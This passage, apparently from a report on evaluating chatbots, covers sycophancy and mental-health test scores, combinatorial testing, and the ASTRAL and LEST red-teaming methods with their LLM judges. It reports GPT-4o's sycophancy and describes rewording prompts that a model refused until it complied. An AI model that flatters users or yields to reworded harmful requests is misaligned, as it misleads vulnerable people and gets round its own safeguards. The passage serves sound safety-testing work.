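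OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when other metrics looked good. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, includes a sycophancy score, on which lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model 0.052 on prepared conversations that resembled real traffic and could draw a bad response. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.

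OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model can learn to satisfy a particular scorer, so the offline improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. The A/B figures come from real conversations, so they are stronger evidence unless the same kind of scorer produced them.

Long conversations were still a problem two and a half years after Bing Chat. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should prevent. OpenAI already tested how its models answered questions about suicide, but the length of the conversation was the weak point.

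That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases. On a new set of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, automated graders rated the August version of GPT-5 compliant with the desired behaviour only 27% of the time, and the updated version 92%. OpenAI had selected the conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so neither figure describes ordinary use. But the August model went through release testing three months after the trouble with GPT-4o, before this test was added. OpenAI also built a set of challenging long conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on them.

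After measuring a model's behaviour, developers still have to decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 on the mental health test, down from 0.944 for the October model, and 0.945 on emotional reliance, down from 0.986. Both scores were far above those of the August version. Early A/B measurements showed slight signs of an improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, but the trials were too small to confirm either. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating.

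The offline tests for GPT-5.1 typically used very long conversations in which earlier models had already given bad replies. Such tests show whether a new model keeps giving bad replies after a conversation has gone wrong, but they show less about whether it would have let the conversation go wrong, because other models wrote the earlier replies.

By May 2026 OpenAI was also testing for danger that becomes clear only across separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can read these notes in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern, so testers have to vary the user's history as well as the current chat. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39%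 in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within single long conversations, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the updated models still failed.

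## Testing combinations of conditions instead of every input

Bing Chat tended to give its strangest replies when a conversation was both long and provocative, so a tester who varied only the length or only the tone might have missed them. Nobody can test every combination of conditions, so software engineers test every combination of a few conditions at a time and accept that larger combinations will go untested. This method has worked well for ordinary software, but several of its assumptions don't hold for language models.

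### How many conditions a failure needs

Records of real faults support testing combinations of conditions instead of every input. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions had to hold at once for each fault to cause a failure. If a microwave oven's control program fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

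One study covered 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the flaw. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of these flaws. Only three flaws required more than two conditions, and the most complex required four. In another study, of early versions of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none required more than six. The true maximum may be lower, because some bug reports were unclear and the researchers counted every condition that might have mattered.

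Kuhn and colleagues also examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing scientific data, which was still in development. The pattern was similar, and across all the software they reviewed, no failure took more than six conditions to trigger. NIST uses the term "interaction rule" for the pattern that one or two factors cause most failures and progressively fewer failures involve three or more.

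Testing every pair of input values is not always enough. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, it found over 80% of the bugs in two categories but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

The records also contain only failures that somebody noticed and described. The other 233 medical recalls lacked the detail needed to count the conditions involved, and a failure that needs eight conditions is hard to reproduce and write up. The data are therefore better evidence about typical faults than about the most complicated ones. However, Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in the released products they studied were easier to trigger than failures in the development projects, although they had expected bugs that survive until release to need rarer combinations.

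### Covering arrays

In a covering array, every combination of values for any $t$ factors appears in at least one test. Suppose a chatbot has three factors with two values each: the language is English or Swahili, the conversation is short or long, and tools are on or off. There are eight full combinations, but four tests contain every pair:

| Test | Language | Conversation | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
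| 1 | English | Short | Off |
| 2 | English | Long | On |
| 3 | Swahili | Short | On |
| 4 | Swahili | Long | Off |

If the chatbot fails whenever someone uses tools in Swahili, test 3 will find the failure. But if it fails only in long Swahili conversations with tools, all four tests will pass.

The savings are much greater with more factors. Kuhn and colleagues take a device with 20 inputs, each of which can have 10 values. Testing it exhaustively would require $10^{20}$ tests. If no fault needs more than four conditions, testers have to cover only the 4-way combinations, and there are

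$$\binom{20}{4} \times 10^4 = 4{,}845 \times 10{,}000 = 48{,}450{,}000$$

of those. Every test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 of these combinations at once. With no repetition at all, 10,000 tests would be enough. Some repetition is unavoidable, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would do.

Covering every $t$-way combination of factors with $v$ values each takes at least $v^t$ tests. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so adding factors requires few extra tests. Raising $t$ requires many more. With 10 values per factor, going from 4-way to 6-way coverage raises the minimum from 10,000 tests to a million.

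The chat product with 20 languages, 50 topics and five other features has ten million full combinations. Covering every pair of values takes at least 1,000 tests, because there are 1,000 pairs of language and topic, and covering every triple takes at least 10,000.

Experienced testers leave gaps when they choose combinations by hand. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) describes nearly 7,500 tests that engineers had written for a NASA spacecraft, but these still missed some pairs. At the train manufacturer Bombardier, hand-written tests covered an average of 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of 6-way combinations.

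### Whether a chat product meets the conditions

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo claim that testing the right combinations of conditions is effectively as good as testing every input only when each variable has a few discrete values and the software doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. They say testers must also know how many conditions it takes to trigger the most complicated fault, but concede that nobody can know this in advance.

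Unlike a power setting, a message has no short list of possible values. Testers therefore have to sort messages into groups, called equivalence classes, and assume that if the system handles one member correctly, it will handle the rest. This assumption is often reasonable for numbers. A heating controller probably treats 20.1 and 20.2 degrees the same way, and an engineer can check the code to make sure. Testers have no such assurance that a language model will treat two wordings of a medical question in Swahili the same way. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, rewording a request greatly changed the risk of a harmful reply.

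A chatbot clearly fails the condition about sequences, because its reply depends on the earlier messages and their order. NIST considers sequences of events a significant factor in system failures and has developed separate tools to measure how well tests cover them. A tester could treat each of a user's first five messages as a factor with ten possible kinds of message. Covering every pair would take at least 100 conversations, compared with 100,000 for every possible sequence. Those tests might well catch a reply that goes wrong when one kind of message follows another, but they wouldn't reliably catch a failure that builds up over 15 provocative messages, because that failure depends on all 15.

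Random sampling adds a difficulty that didn't arise in the 2004 paper. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker explain that in a deterministic system, a combination that appears in a passing test can't be enough to cause a failure. But a chatbot may pass a test once and fail it the next time. By the rule of three, testers need about 300 runs of each test to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. For 20,000 tests, that is six million runs.

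The interaction rule describes code that people wrote, where the faulty part often runs only when one or two values pass a check. A language model computes its reply from all the tokens in its input, and there is no obvious reason why six or fewer conditions should be enough to trigger its failures.

Covering arrays still suit the parts of a product that have discrete settings, such as the interface language, the type of file a user uploads and whether tools are on. Testers can cover these combinations fully and then try many prompts under each one. But the coverage guarantee doesn't extend to the text of the prompts.

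### Combinations missing from training data

Developers can count combinations in training data as well as in tests. If $D^t$ is the set of $t$-way combinations that appear in a dataset $D$, and $U^t$ is the set of all valid ones, the dataset's $t$-way coverage is

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}.$$

Many valid combinations may never occur in practice, so it is often more useful to compare two datasets with each other. Set-difference coverage is the share of combinations in one dataset, $A$, that are missing from another, $B$. To calculate it, subtract from 1 the share of $A$'s combinations that $B$ also contains:

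$$1 - \frac{|A^t \cap B^t|}{|A^t|}.$$

Despite its name, a higher value means that more combinations are missing. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker give the example of a self-driving vehicle whose simulations include snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine, even though snow and sunshine each appear separately. If the vehicle meets all three situations, one of the three pairs is missing from its training data, so the measure is 1/3.

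Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small image classifier on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors:

- which digit it showed;
- whether that digit was a 0, 6, 8 or 9, which have closed loops;
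- how dense the writing was, in four bands;
- where the image fell among 25 regions of a map produced by an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images.

The table shows accuracy at each angle and the share of pairs missing in each direction. The last two columns split the rotated images into those whose pairs all appeared in the upright images ("covered") and those with at least one new pair.

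| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 0.15 | 0.07 | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 0.25 | 0.07 | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 21% | 9% |

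At every angle, the classifier did worse on images containing a pair that was absent from the training data, so missing combinations do help identify harder inputs. But covering every pair did not ensure accuracy, since the classifier still got about half of the fully covered images wrong at 45 degrees.

The overall measure is harder to interpret. A developer worried about untrained conditions would look at combinations that occur in use but not in training (the fourth column), but those figures barely follow accuracy. The figures that do follow it count training combinations that are absent from the new data. Cody and colleagues also report that the correlation disappeared when they left out the autoencoder factor, because two of the other factors hardly change when a digit rotates. The researchers could choose a factor that responds to rotation because they knew that rotation was the problem,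 but the developer of a chat product would have to guess which factors to include.

Cody and colleagues then widened the training data. One classifier trained on 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees, and another on 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. On 30,000 test images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the number with a pair not seen in training fell from 1,337 to 232, and overall accuracy rose from about 73% to about 85%. Coverage may not be the reason for the improvement, because the second classifier also had a third more images and had trained on one of the three test angles. Its accuracy on the images that remained uncovered was slightly lower, at 23% against 30%.

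Adding the missing combinations directly was less successful. Fine-tuning the upright classifier only on heavily rotated images with new pairs didn't improve its average performance, and mixing such images into a random sample made the results worse. These images may have been odd cases that don't help the classifier much with ordinary ones. Sampling more broadly from the regions of the autoencoder's map where new pairs occurred worked better.

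Researchers disagree about whether coverage predicts error. Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that most of the combinations in the full set $U^t$ are unnatural, and in their first experiments they found no correlation between coverage and the number of mistakes on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues say their MNIST results clearly falsify this. That seems too strong, because Li's group measured which parts of a network the tests activated, while the MNIST study measured features of the images. The correlation in the MNIST study also depended on one well-chosen factor.

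Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, extended the work to six small public datasets, including measurements of wine, rice and breast tumours. They compared the coverage of correctly and incorrectly classified examples, and tested whether metric learning, which moves examples of different classes further apart, widened the gap between the two. It did in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no significant difference in five, and narrowed the gap in the three that used the rice data. They conclude that the results still depend heavily on the dataset. An accurate classifier also makes few mistakes, so its misclassified examples form a small set, which contains fewer combinations whatever caused the mistakes. The size of the set could therefore produce part of the gap, and might explain why the gap grew with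 accuracy.

Missing combinations are also a reasonable but unexceptional guide to which data to collect. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), Katragadda, Cody and colleagues used them to choose which examples people should label next, again on six small datasets. Their best version, which also considered the model's uncertainty, came first in six trials, compared with seven for an established method that picks examples on which several models disagree.

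### Changing an image and a question together

None of these training experiments involved a language model. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested combinations on models that answer questions about images. It took 1,500 questions from three public collections and altered the images in five ways: blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast. It also altered the text in five ways: typos, slips to a neighbouring key, the character mix-ups that scanning software makes, irregular spacing or punctuation, and random capitals. Each change came in four strengths, so every question had 20 altered images and 20 altered texts, which gave $20 \times 20 = 400$ combinations. Two people checked 300 of the altered questions and found that all kept their meaning.

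Wan and Wang ran the original, all 40 single changes and all 400 joint changes on four small open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, collecting about 2.6 million answers. With these results, they could work out what any smaller set of the tests would have missed.

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when either the image was slightly blurred or the text had mild scanning errors, but answered "Brown" when both happened. The model passed all 40 single changes to that question and all 25 joint changes that altered both the image and the text at full strength. It failed on only four of the 400 joint changes.

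Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly both in their original form and when each change was made alone, but it got 28.7% of them wrong under at least one combination of changes. For the newer Qwen3-VL, the share was 25.8% of 658 questions. Yet the two models failed only 0.51% and 0.42%, respectively, of the tests that combined changes to these questions.

Both figures are right, but one is a share of tests and the other is a share of questions. Applying 400 joint changes to each of the 540 questions gives 216,000 tests, and Qwen2.5-VL failed 1,111 of them, or 0.51%. Those failures fell on 155 questions, or 28.7% of the 540. On average, an affected question failed about seven of its 400 tests.

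The share of affected questions could have been much higher. If every joint test had failed independently at the same rate, the chance that a question failed at least once would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.00514)^{400} \approx 0.87.$$

The actual share was a third of that because the failures clustered on certain questions. Wan and Wang also measured the clustering by counting the questions that failed under two or more joint changes, which were 21.9% of the total. They calculated that the figure would have been about 4.6% if failures had occurred at random, at a rate low enough to affect only 28.7% of the questions.

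The 0.51% is closer to what a user would experience, although it weights all 400 joint changes equally and nobody knows how often people send a noisy photo with a mistyped question. The 28.7% is the share of questions with a failure on at least one of the 400 changes, so it depends on how many changes the testers tried. When Wan and Wang kept only three of the five image changes and three of the five text changes, the average share for Qwen2.5-VL fell to 16.4%.

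They also checked whether the failures were real. When they reran all the Qwen failures, about 90% happened again. They reviewed 71 cases where a question had only one failure, since a single grading mistake would matter most there, and judged 80% of those failures valid. Discarding the other 20% would reduce the share for Qwen2.5-VL by only a little over one percentage point.

### Which combinations to test first

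A developer who can afford 25 joint tests per question has to choose among the 400. Wan and Wang compared several ways of choosing, and measured the share of affected questions that each one found:

| Tests chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| By a pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| In an order learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

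The covering arrays had four factors: the type of image change, its strength, the type of text change and its strength. With five types of image change and five of text change, covering every pair takes at least 25 tests. The arrays did better than random choice, but even the best of the 64 tried did worse than the simple rule of trying the strongest changes first. The table shows the average for the 64 arrays.

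A pairwise array tries blur with scanning errors only once, at one of 16 combinations of strength. In the "Black" and "Brown" example, four of those 16 failed, so testing a random one of these combinations would find the problem one time in four. To guarantee finding it, the array would have to cover all four factors together, which means running all 400 tests. The failure also depended on the question, and treating the question as a fifth factor would add 1,500 values for the array to cover.

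Testing only strong changes also misses some failures. Among the questions that passed all 25 full-strength combinations, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed another joint change. The software made each version separately, so a stronger change was not simply more of a weaker one. The typos could fall on different words, and one strength might brighten an image while another darkened it.

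Wan and Wang got the learned order by ranking joint changes by how often they had caused failures in the other three models, using different images from those in the test. The learned order had the greatest advantage over the strongest-first rule when tests were scarce. After 10 tests per question, it had found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions, while the strongest-first rule had found about 30%. By 200 tests there was little difference.

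Collecting the records used to set the order took more than 300,000 model calls, compared with about 12,000 to screen a new model on 300 questions and run the 25 joint tests. A developer who has already tested earlier models this thoroughly can reuse the results with little extra work. But an order learned from old failures is least likely to help with a failure that earlier models didn't have, and even here it missed a fifth of the affected questions.

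Average performance is much easier to predict. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tested five small models, four on images and one on pairs of written questions, with one or two changes at a time. They used the results to predict average accuracy under three or four changes together, and report an overall error of less than 7%. The simplest way to predict this is to multiply the accuracies under each change. If a model keeps 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy under three changes that act independently, it should keep about 50% under all three. Arif and colleagues instead trained a statistical model to allow for changes that interact. One of its largest errors, about 11 percentage points, came where all three changes were severe and the statistical model had the least data on similar cases. A developer could use this method to decide whether a model is good enough on average for blurred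 photos, but not to identify the questions it fails on.

### Consistency in frontier models

The models in M3-Test are much weaker than the best commercial ones, which make far fewer mistakes on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured how consistently 18 recent models avoid such mistakes. They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, which differ in details such as names, clause order or image layout. Each model answered every question six times.

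A family's score is the chance that four tries at each of its four questions, drawn from the six recorded tries, are all correct. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to question $j$, that chance is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \bigg/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

This measure is severe because one wrong answer among a family's 24 reduces the score from 1 to 1/3. The table shows the results for five of the models.

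| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Refusals account for part of the Claude models' drop in score. Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% if Kelly and colleagues had counted refusals and unfinished answers as correct.

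GPT-6.2 Astra's errors, like the Qwen models', were concentrated in particular questions. If it had an independent 2.2% chance of error on every try, it would get all 16 tries at a question right only about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because it nearly always got a given question either right on every try or wrong on every try. Repeating a question would reveal few new errors in this model, but across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

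The families also test the assumption behind equivalence classes. If the four variants were equivalent, a model that failed one would usually fail the others. Kelly and colleagues found that failures on the variants were only weakly related. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 80.5%, just three points above the 77.4% it would have had if the failures were unrelated. For the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on exactly one question, and the model got the other three right on all six tries. A tester who picked one question at random from such a family would miss the problem question three times in four and mark the whole family as safe.

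Different models often failed on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three variants together had only 11 wrong answers. This is probably also why the order learned from other models worked so well in M3-Test. Records of the exact prompts that earlier models failed may be more useful to a tester than another well-balanced grid of categories.

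These scores understate how reliable the models are on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of their screening models got it wrong, though most of the 18 models came out after they finished collecting questions. About three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. The exam measures correct answers, not safe behaviour, and consists of single questions with no tools or earlier conversation.

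Kelly and colleagues tested one combination of the kind that covering arrays handle well. Developers can set how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort reduced its family score only from 69.9% to 66.8% on image-reading questions, but from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions. A tester who tried the low setting only on images would conclude that it made little difference. Testing every effort setting with every type of question would expose the problem with a few dozen families, and safety testers can build similar grids from topics and styles of request.

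## Testing prompts by category and by documented claim

Testers who want to know whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests usually start with a list of topics. In *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, Google advises product teams to cover every safety policy, a broad range of topics and wordings, and uncommon but possible uses. It suggests writing dozens of prompts per category by hand and then generating more with software. Filling such a list is easier than knowing what the results show about untested prompts. The categories may also have little connection to the developer's claims about the model.

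### A grid of topics, styles and persuasion techniques

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that writes safety tests and grades the replies automatically. It is meant as an alternative to fixed collections of harmful prompts, which cover some topics much more heavily than others, go out of date, and can end up in the training data of the models they are supposed to test. One such collection mentioned fentanyl in only one of 839 drug-related entries.

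ASTRAL sorts prompts by three features:

- 14 safety categories, including self-harm, privacy violation, financial crime and terrorism;
- 6 writing styles: slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role-play, misspellings and questions;
- 5 persuasion techniques: citing evidence, citing an expert, citing an authority, presenting something false as fact, and appealing to logic.

That makes $14 \times 6 \times 5 = 420$ cells. One of them holds requests about financial crime that are written in slang and cite an expert. The grid is small enough to fill completely, so the tool doesn't need a covering array, although it can use one if testers add more features.

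GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, writes the prompts for each cell. It can draw on 20 stored prompts from the category, all of which drew unsafe replies in earlier tests, and it is given three examples of the style and three of the persuasion technique. It can also search the news, so some prompts refer to recent events. The tool sends each prompt to the model under test, and GPT-3.5 then judges the reply without access to the prompt. It labels the reply safe, unsafe or unknown, counting refusals as safe, and gives a reason.

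Ugarte and colleagues compared 1,260 of these prompts with the same number drawn at random from BeaverTails, a public collection. On five of the seven models they tested, at least two of the tool's three versions produced more than twice as many unsafe verdicts as the random prompts. Adding news search raised the number of unsafe verdicts for Llama 2 from 21 to 54, perhaps because the model was 16 months old and had not been trained on the events. It made little difference for OpenAI's models. All these verdicts came from the judge, and nobody checked them by hand.

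### The grid applied to o3-mini

In January 2025 OpenAI gave the same research group early access to a beta version of o3-mini. The model is now long out of date, but the test is still a good example of what a full grid can show. The group ran 24 prompts for every cell, nine written in November 2024 and 15 in January 2025, for a total of 10,080 tests (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025, *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*). The judge labelled 122 replies unsafe and 29 unknown. The researchers read all 151 and confirmed 87 as unsafe, 79 that the judge had labelled unsafe and eight that it had labelled unknown.

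On these figures the failure rate is 0.9%, but the researchers counted as safe 4,491 prompts that produced an error message about a policy violation. A filter outside the model had apparently blocked these prompts before the model read them. Of the 5,589 prompts that seem to have reached the model, 1.6% received a confirmed unsafe reply.

The lower figure describes the model and filter together, which is what matters to a user if the filter stays. Neither figure describes the model without the filter, because nobody knows how it would have answered the blocked prompts, which may have been the most harmful ones. Arrieta and colleagues didn't know whether OpenAI would keep the filter, and recommended rerunning the blocked tests if it didn't. The filter also makes it hard to compare o3-mini with earlier models. The November prompts led to 215 unsafe verdicts for GPT-4o and only 49 for o3-mini,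 but no filter had blocked them when the group tested GPT-4o.

Every cell contained prompts, yet the result for any single cell is weak evidence. Suppose all 24 prompts in a cell reached the model and it passed every one. If they were a random sample of the cell, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate there would be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.12.$$

The model could still fail on about one prompt in eight. That bound would apply only to the kind of prompt GPT-3.5 generates from the same few examples, which may be quite unlike what people type.

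The politics category shows how much the choice of prompts within a cell can matter. It has 30 cells. The researchers confirmed four failures among the 270 prompts written for those cells in November and 29 among the 450 written in January, a rise from 1.5% to 6.4%. They ran both sets on the same model within about a week, so the difference probably comes from the prompts. Many of the January prompts mentioned Donald Trump's pardons of people convicted over the attack of January 6, 2021, which had just happened. A tester with only the November prompts would have marked all 30 cells as covered. (Only a third of the November prompts came from the version of the tool that searches the news, which may explain part of the gap.)

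A prompt can also fill a cell without testing much. One sample prompt in the ASTRAL paper, from the animal abuse category, asks how communities could prevent cruelty to animals. A helpful answer doesn't show whether the model would help someone hurt an animal.

What counts as unsafe is also not always obvious. Arrieta and colleagues, who work in Spain, mention a reply that gave arguments for letting civilians use firearms, and acknowledge that people in other countries might find it acceptable.

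### Starting from the developer's own claims

A grid of topics reflects what the testers think is dangerous. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from developers' claims about their own models. It presents LEST, a method for finding prompts that could prove statements in a system card wrong. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and behaviour. The paper applies LEST to the cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three areas: mental health and self-harm, violent and other harmful content, and fairness.

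Software pulled 178 candidate statements from the two cards. Three researchers read them and, by majority vote, classified 56 as claims about the model. The others were mostly descriptions of tests, plans or policies. The researchers found that anyone could check 29 of the claims by sending prompts to the model. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or a testing process that outsiders can't repeat.

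The researchers took their test prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of 440 harmful requests, selecting 97 that fitted the three areas. They counted a prompt as covering a claim only if at least two of the three researchers agreed that the reply would be evidence about that particular claim. By this standard, the prompts covered only 17 of the 29 testable claims, even though the benchmark had prompts in every relevant category.

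LEST tests for one kind of failure, in which a model refuses a request and then complies with a reworded version of it. This failure doesn't contradict every claim. For example, one of the cards states that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", so a model that complies is behaving as described. The researchers found 11 claims that the failure would contradict, and the prompts covered nine of them. The table accounts for all 56 claims.

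| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| Nobody can test it with prompts | 27 |
| Testable, but not by checking for refusals | 18 |
| Testable by checking for refusals, but no prompt covered it | 2 |
| Tested, no counterexample observed | 3 |
| Tested, counterexample confirmed | 6 |

### From 312 apparent failures to 19

Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 original prompts. Moshood and colleagues then altered the prompts with software that replaced words with synonyms, added or deleted an adjective or adverb, changed "I" to "a person" or the reverse, paraphrased the whole request, or replaced one social group with another. They used automatic checks to remove versions that were ungrammatical, too different in meaning from the original or nearly identical to it, and sent the remaining 1,836 to both models.

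Three guard models voted on whether each reply was a refusal. Their votes flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but complied with an altered one. The researchers read all 312 and confirmed 19.

The largest group of false alarms came from faulty tests. In 159 cases the altered prompt no longer asked for anything harmful, so the model had no reason to refuse. Another 94 were errors by the judges, in which the prompt was still harmful, or might have been, but the reply didn't really comply. The researchers couldn't classify the remaining 40.

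Faulty tests were much more common among the apparent failures than among the altered prompts in general. In a sample of 150 altered prompts, 89% had kept their harmful intent, but only 28% of the 312 flagged cases clearly had. When real failures are rare, a set of tests can be mostly sound and still produce a list of failures that is mostly wrong. The two models received about 3,400 altered versions of prompts they had originally refused. If a tenth of those had become harmless, there would be about 340 prompts that a well-behaved model might answer, compared with 19 confirmed failures.

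The researchers ran each flagged prompt four more times, and the judges again labelled about 80% of the replies as compliance. This consistency doesn't prove that the failures are real, because a model will also answer a harmless question every time someone asks it.

Anyone relying on the judges alone would have reported that about 9% of the altered prompts broke through. The confirmed share was 0.6%.

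### Six contradicted claims

Those few failures contradicted six of the nine claims that LEST could test. This proportion is much higher than 0.6% partly because one reply can contradict several claims at once. Four of the six claims were about how Claude Opus 4.8 handles mental health, and a single altered prompt produced the evidence against all four. The evidence against a fifth claim, about fairness, also came from one altered prompt. The sixth was about GPT-5.5 and harmful content, an area in which that model had seven confirmed failures.

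Whether a reply contradicts a claim can also depend on how one reads the claim. Anthropic made the fairness claim while discussing a benchmark of questions about social groups. It reported that the model sometimes declined questions it could have answered, which "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". LEST's altered prompt was a question about which slurs people would use against a particular group, and the model listed some in the first run and in four repeats. Moshood and colleagues count this as a counterexample because they read the claim as a general one about the model. Someone who read it as a description of the benchmark results would disagree, but might still object to the reply.

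The researchers often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.46 on which claims a failure to refuse would contradict and 0.56 on which flagged cases were real, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What "no counterexample observed" means

Moshood and colleagues report "no counterexample observed" for the other three claims. They do not call these claims verified, because a claim that holds for every tested prompt could still fail for an untested one.

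The phrase covers only the prompts linked to the claim, the seven kinds of alteration, and a model with default settings and no system prompt. It also depends on the judges, because people read only the replies that the judges flagged. Nobody read the more than 3,000 other replies, so any real failure among them would have counted as a refusal.

Two of the three claims concern Claude Opus 4.8 and harmful content, a category in which the model had six confirmed failures. None of the six came from a prompt that the researchers had linked to either claim, so both claims kept the label "no counterexample observed". A report organized by category would therefore include six harmful-content failures that a report organized by claim would omit.

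### Which way judges err

The judges in LEST raised far too many alarms, but other judges mostly err by missing failures. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies. Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm when its instructions contained no examples, and about five when they did. Another judge raised false alarms more often than it missed violations, and a safety filter often stopped yet another from rating the worst replies.

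*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit violence. When a model grades the tests, the results can therefore be much less reliable for some topics than for others, even if each topic has the same number of tests.

A judge's error rate can also vary between the conditions being compared. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to judge an AI agent's answers to 855 requests, with and without access to its memory of earlier tasks, and compared the verdicts with a person's. The judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe answers (4.5%) as unsafe without memory, and 112 of 678 (16.5%) with memory. It missed four unsafe answers in one condition and two in the other. A developer who compared the two versions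 using only the judge's verdicts would have overestimated how much memory increased the number of unsafe answers.

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct for it. Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $r$ the judge's recall and $q$ its false positive rate, the share of safe replies it flags. The share of all replies that it flags is then

$$s = rp + q(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{s-q}{r-q}.$$

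Ugarte and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-3.5, and other models on 353 safe and 353 unsafe replies. GPT-3.5 had the best overall result, flagging about 90% of the unsafe replies and 2.4% of the safe ones. GPT-4 missed 26% of the unsafe replies, and Llama Guard, a model built for this task, missed 64%.

In the o3-mini test, the judge labelled 122 of the 5,589 unblocked replies unsafe, or 2.2%. The formula turns this into a failure rate of about −0.3%, which is impossible. This happened because the judge's error rates had changed. It wrongly labelled 43 of o3-mini's safe replies unsafe, a rate of about 0.8%, roughly a third of the rate the earlier measurement suggested. The earlier replies had all come from GPT-3.5, so o3-mini's may have been easier to recognise as safe. The judge's recall may also have changed, but Arrieta and colleagues didn't measure it, because they didn't check any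 of the replies the judge had labelled safe.

There were 5,438 of those replies, too many to read in full, but people could have read a random sample. If they had read 300 and found no failures, the rule of three would put the rate of missed failures below about 1%. There could still have been up to 54 missed failures, compared with the 87 confirmed ones.

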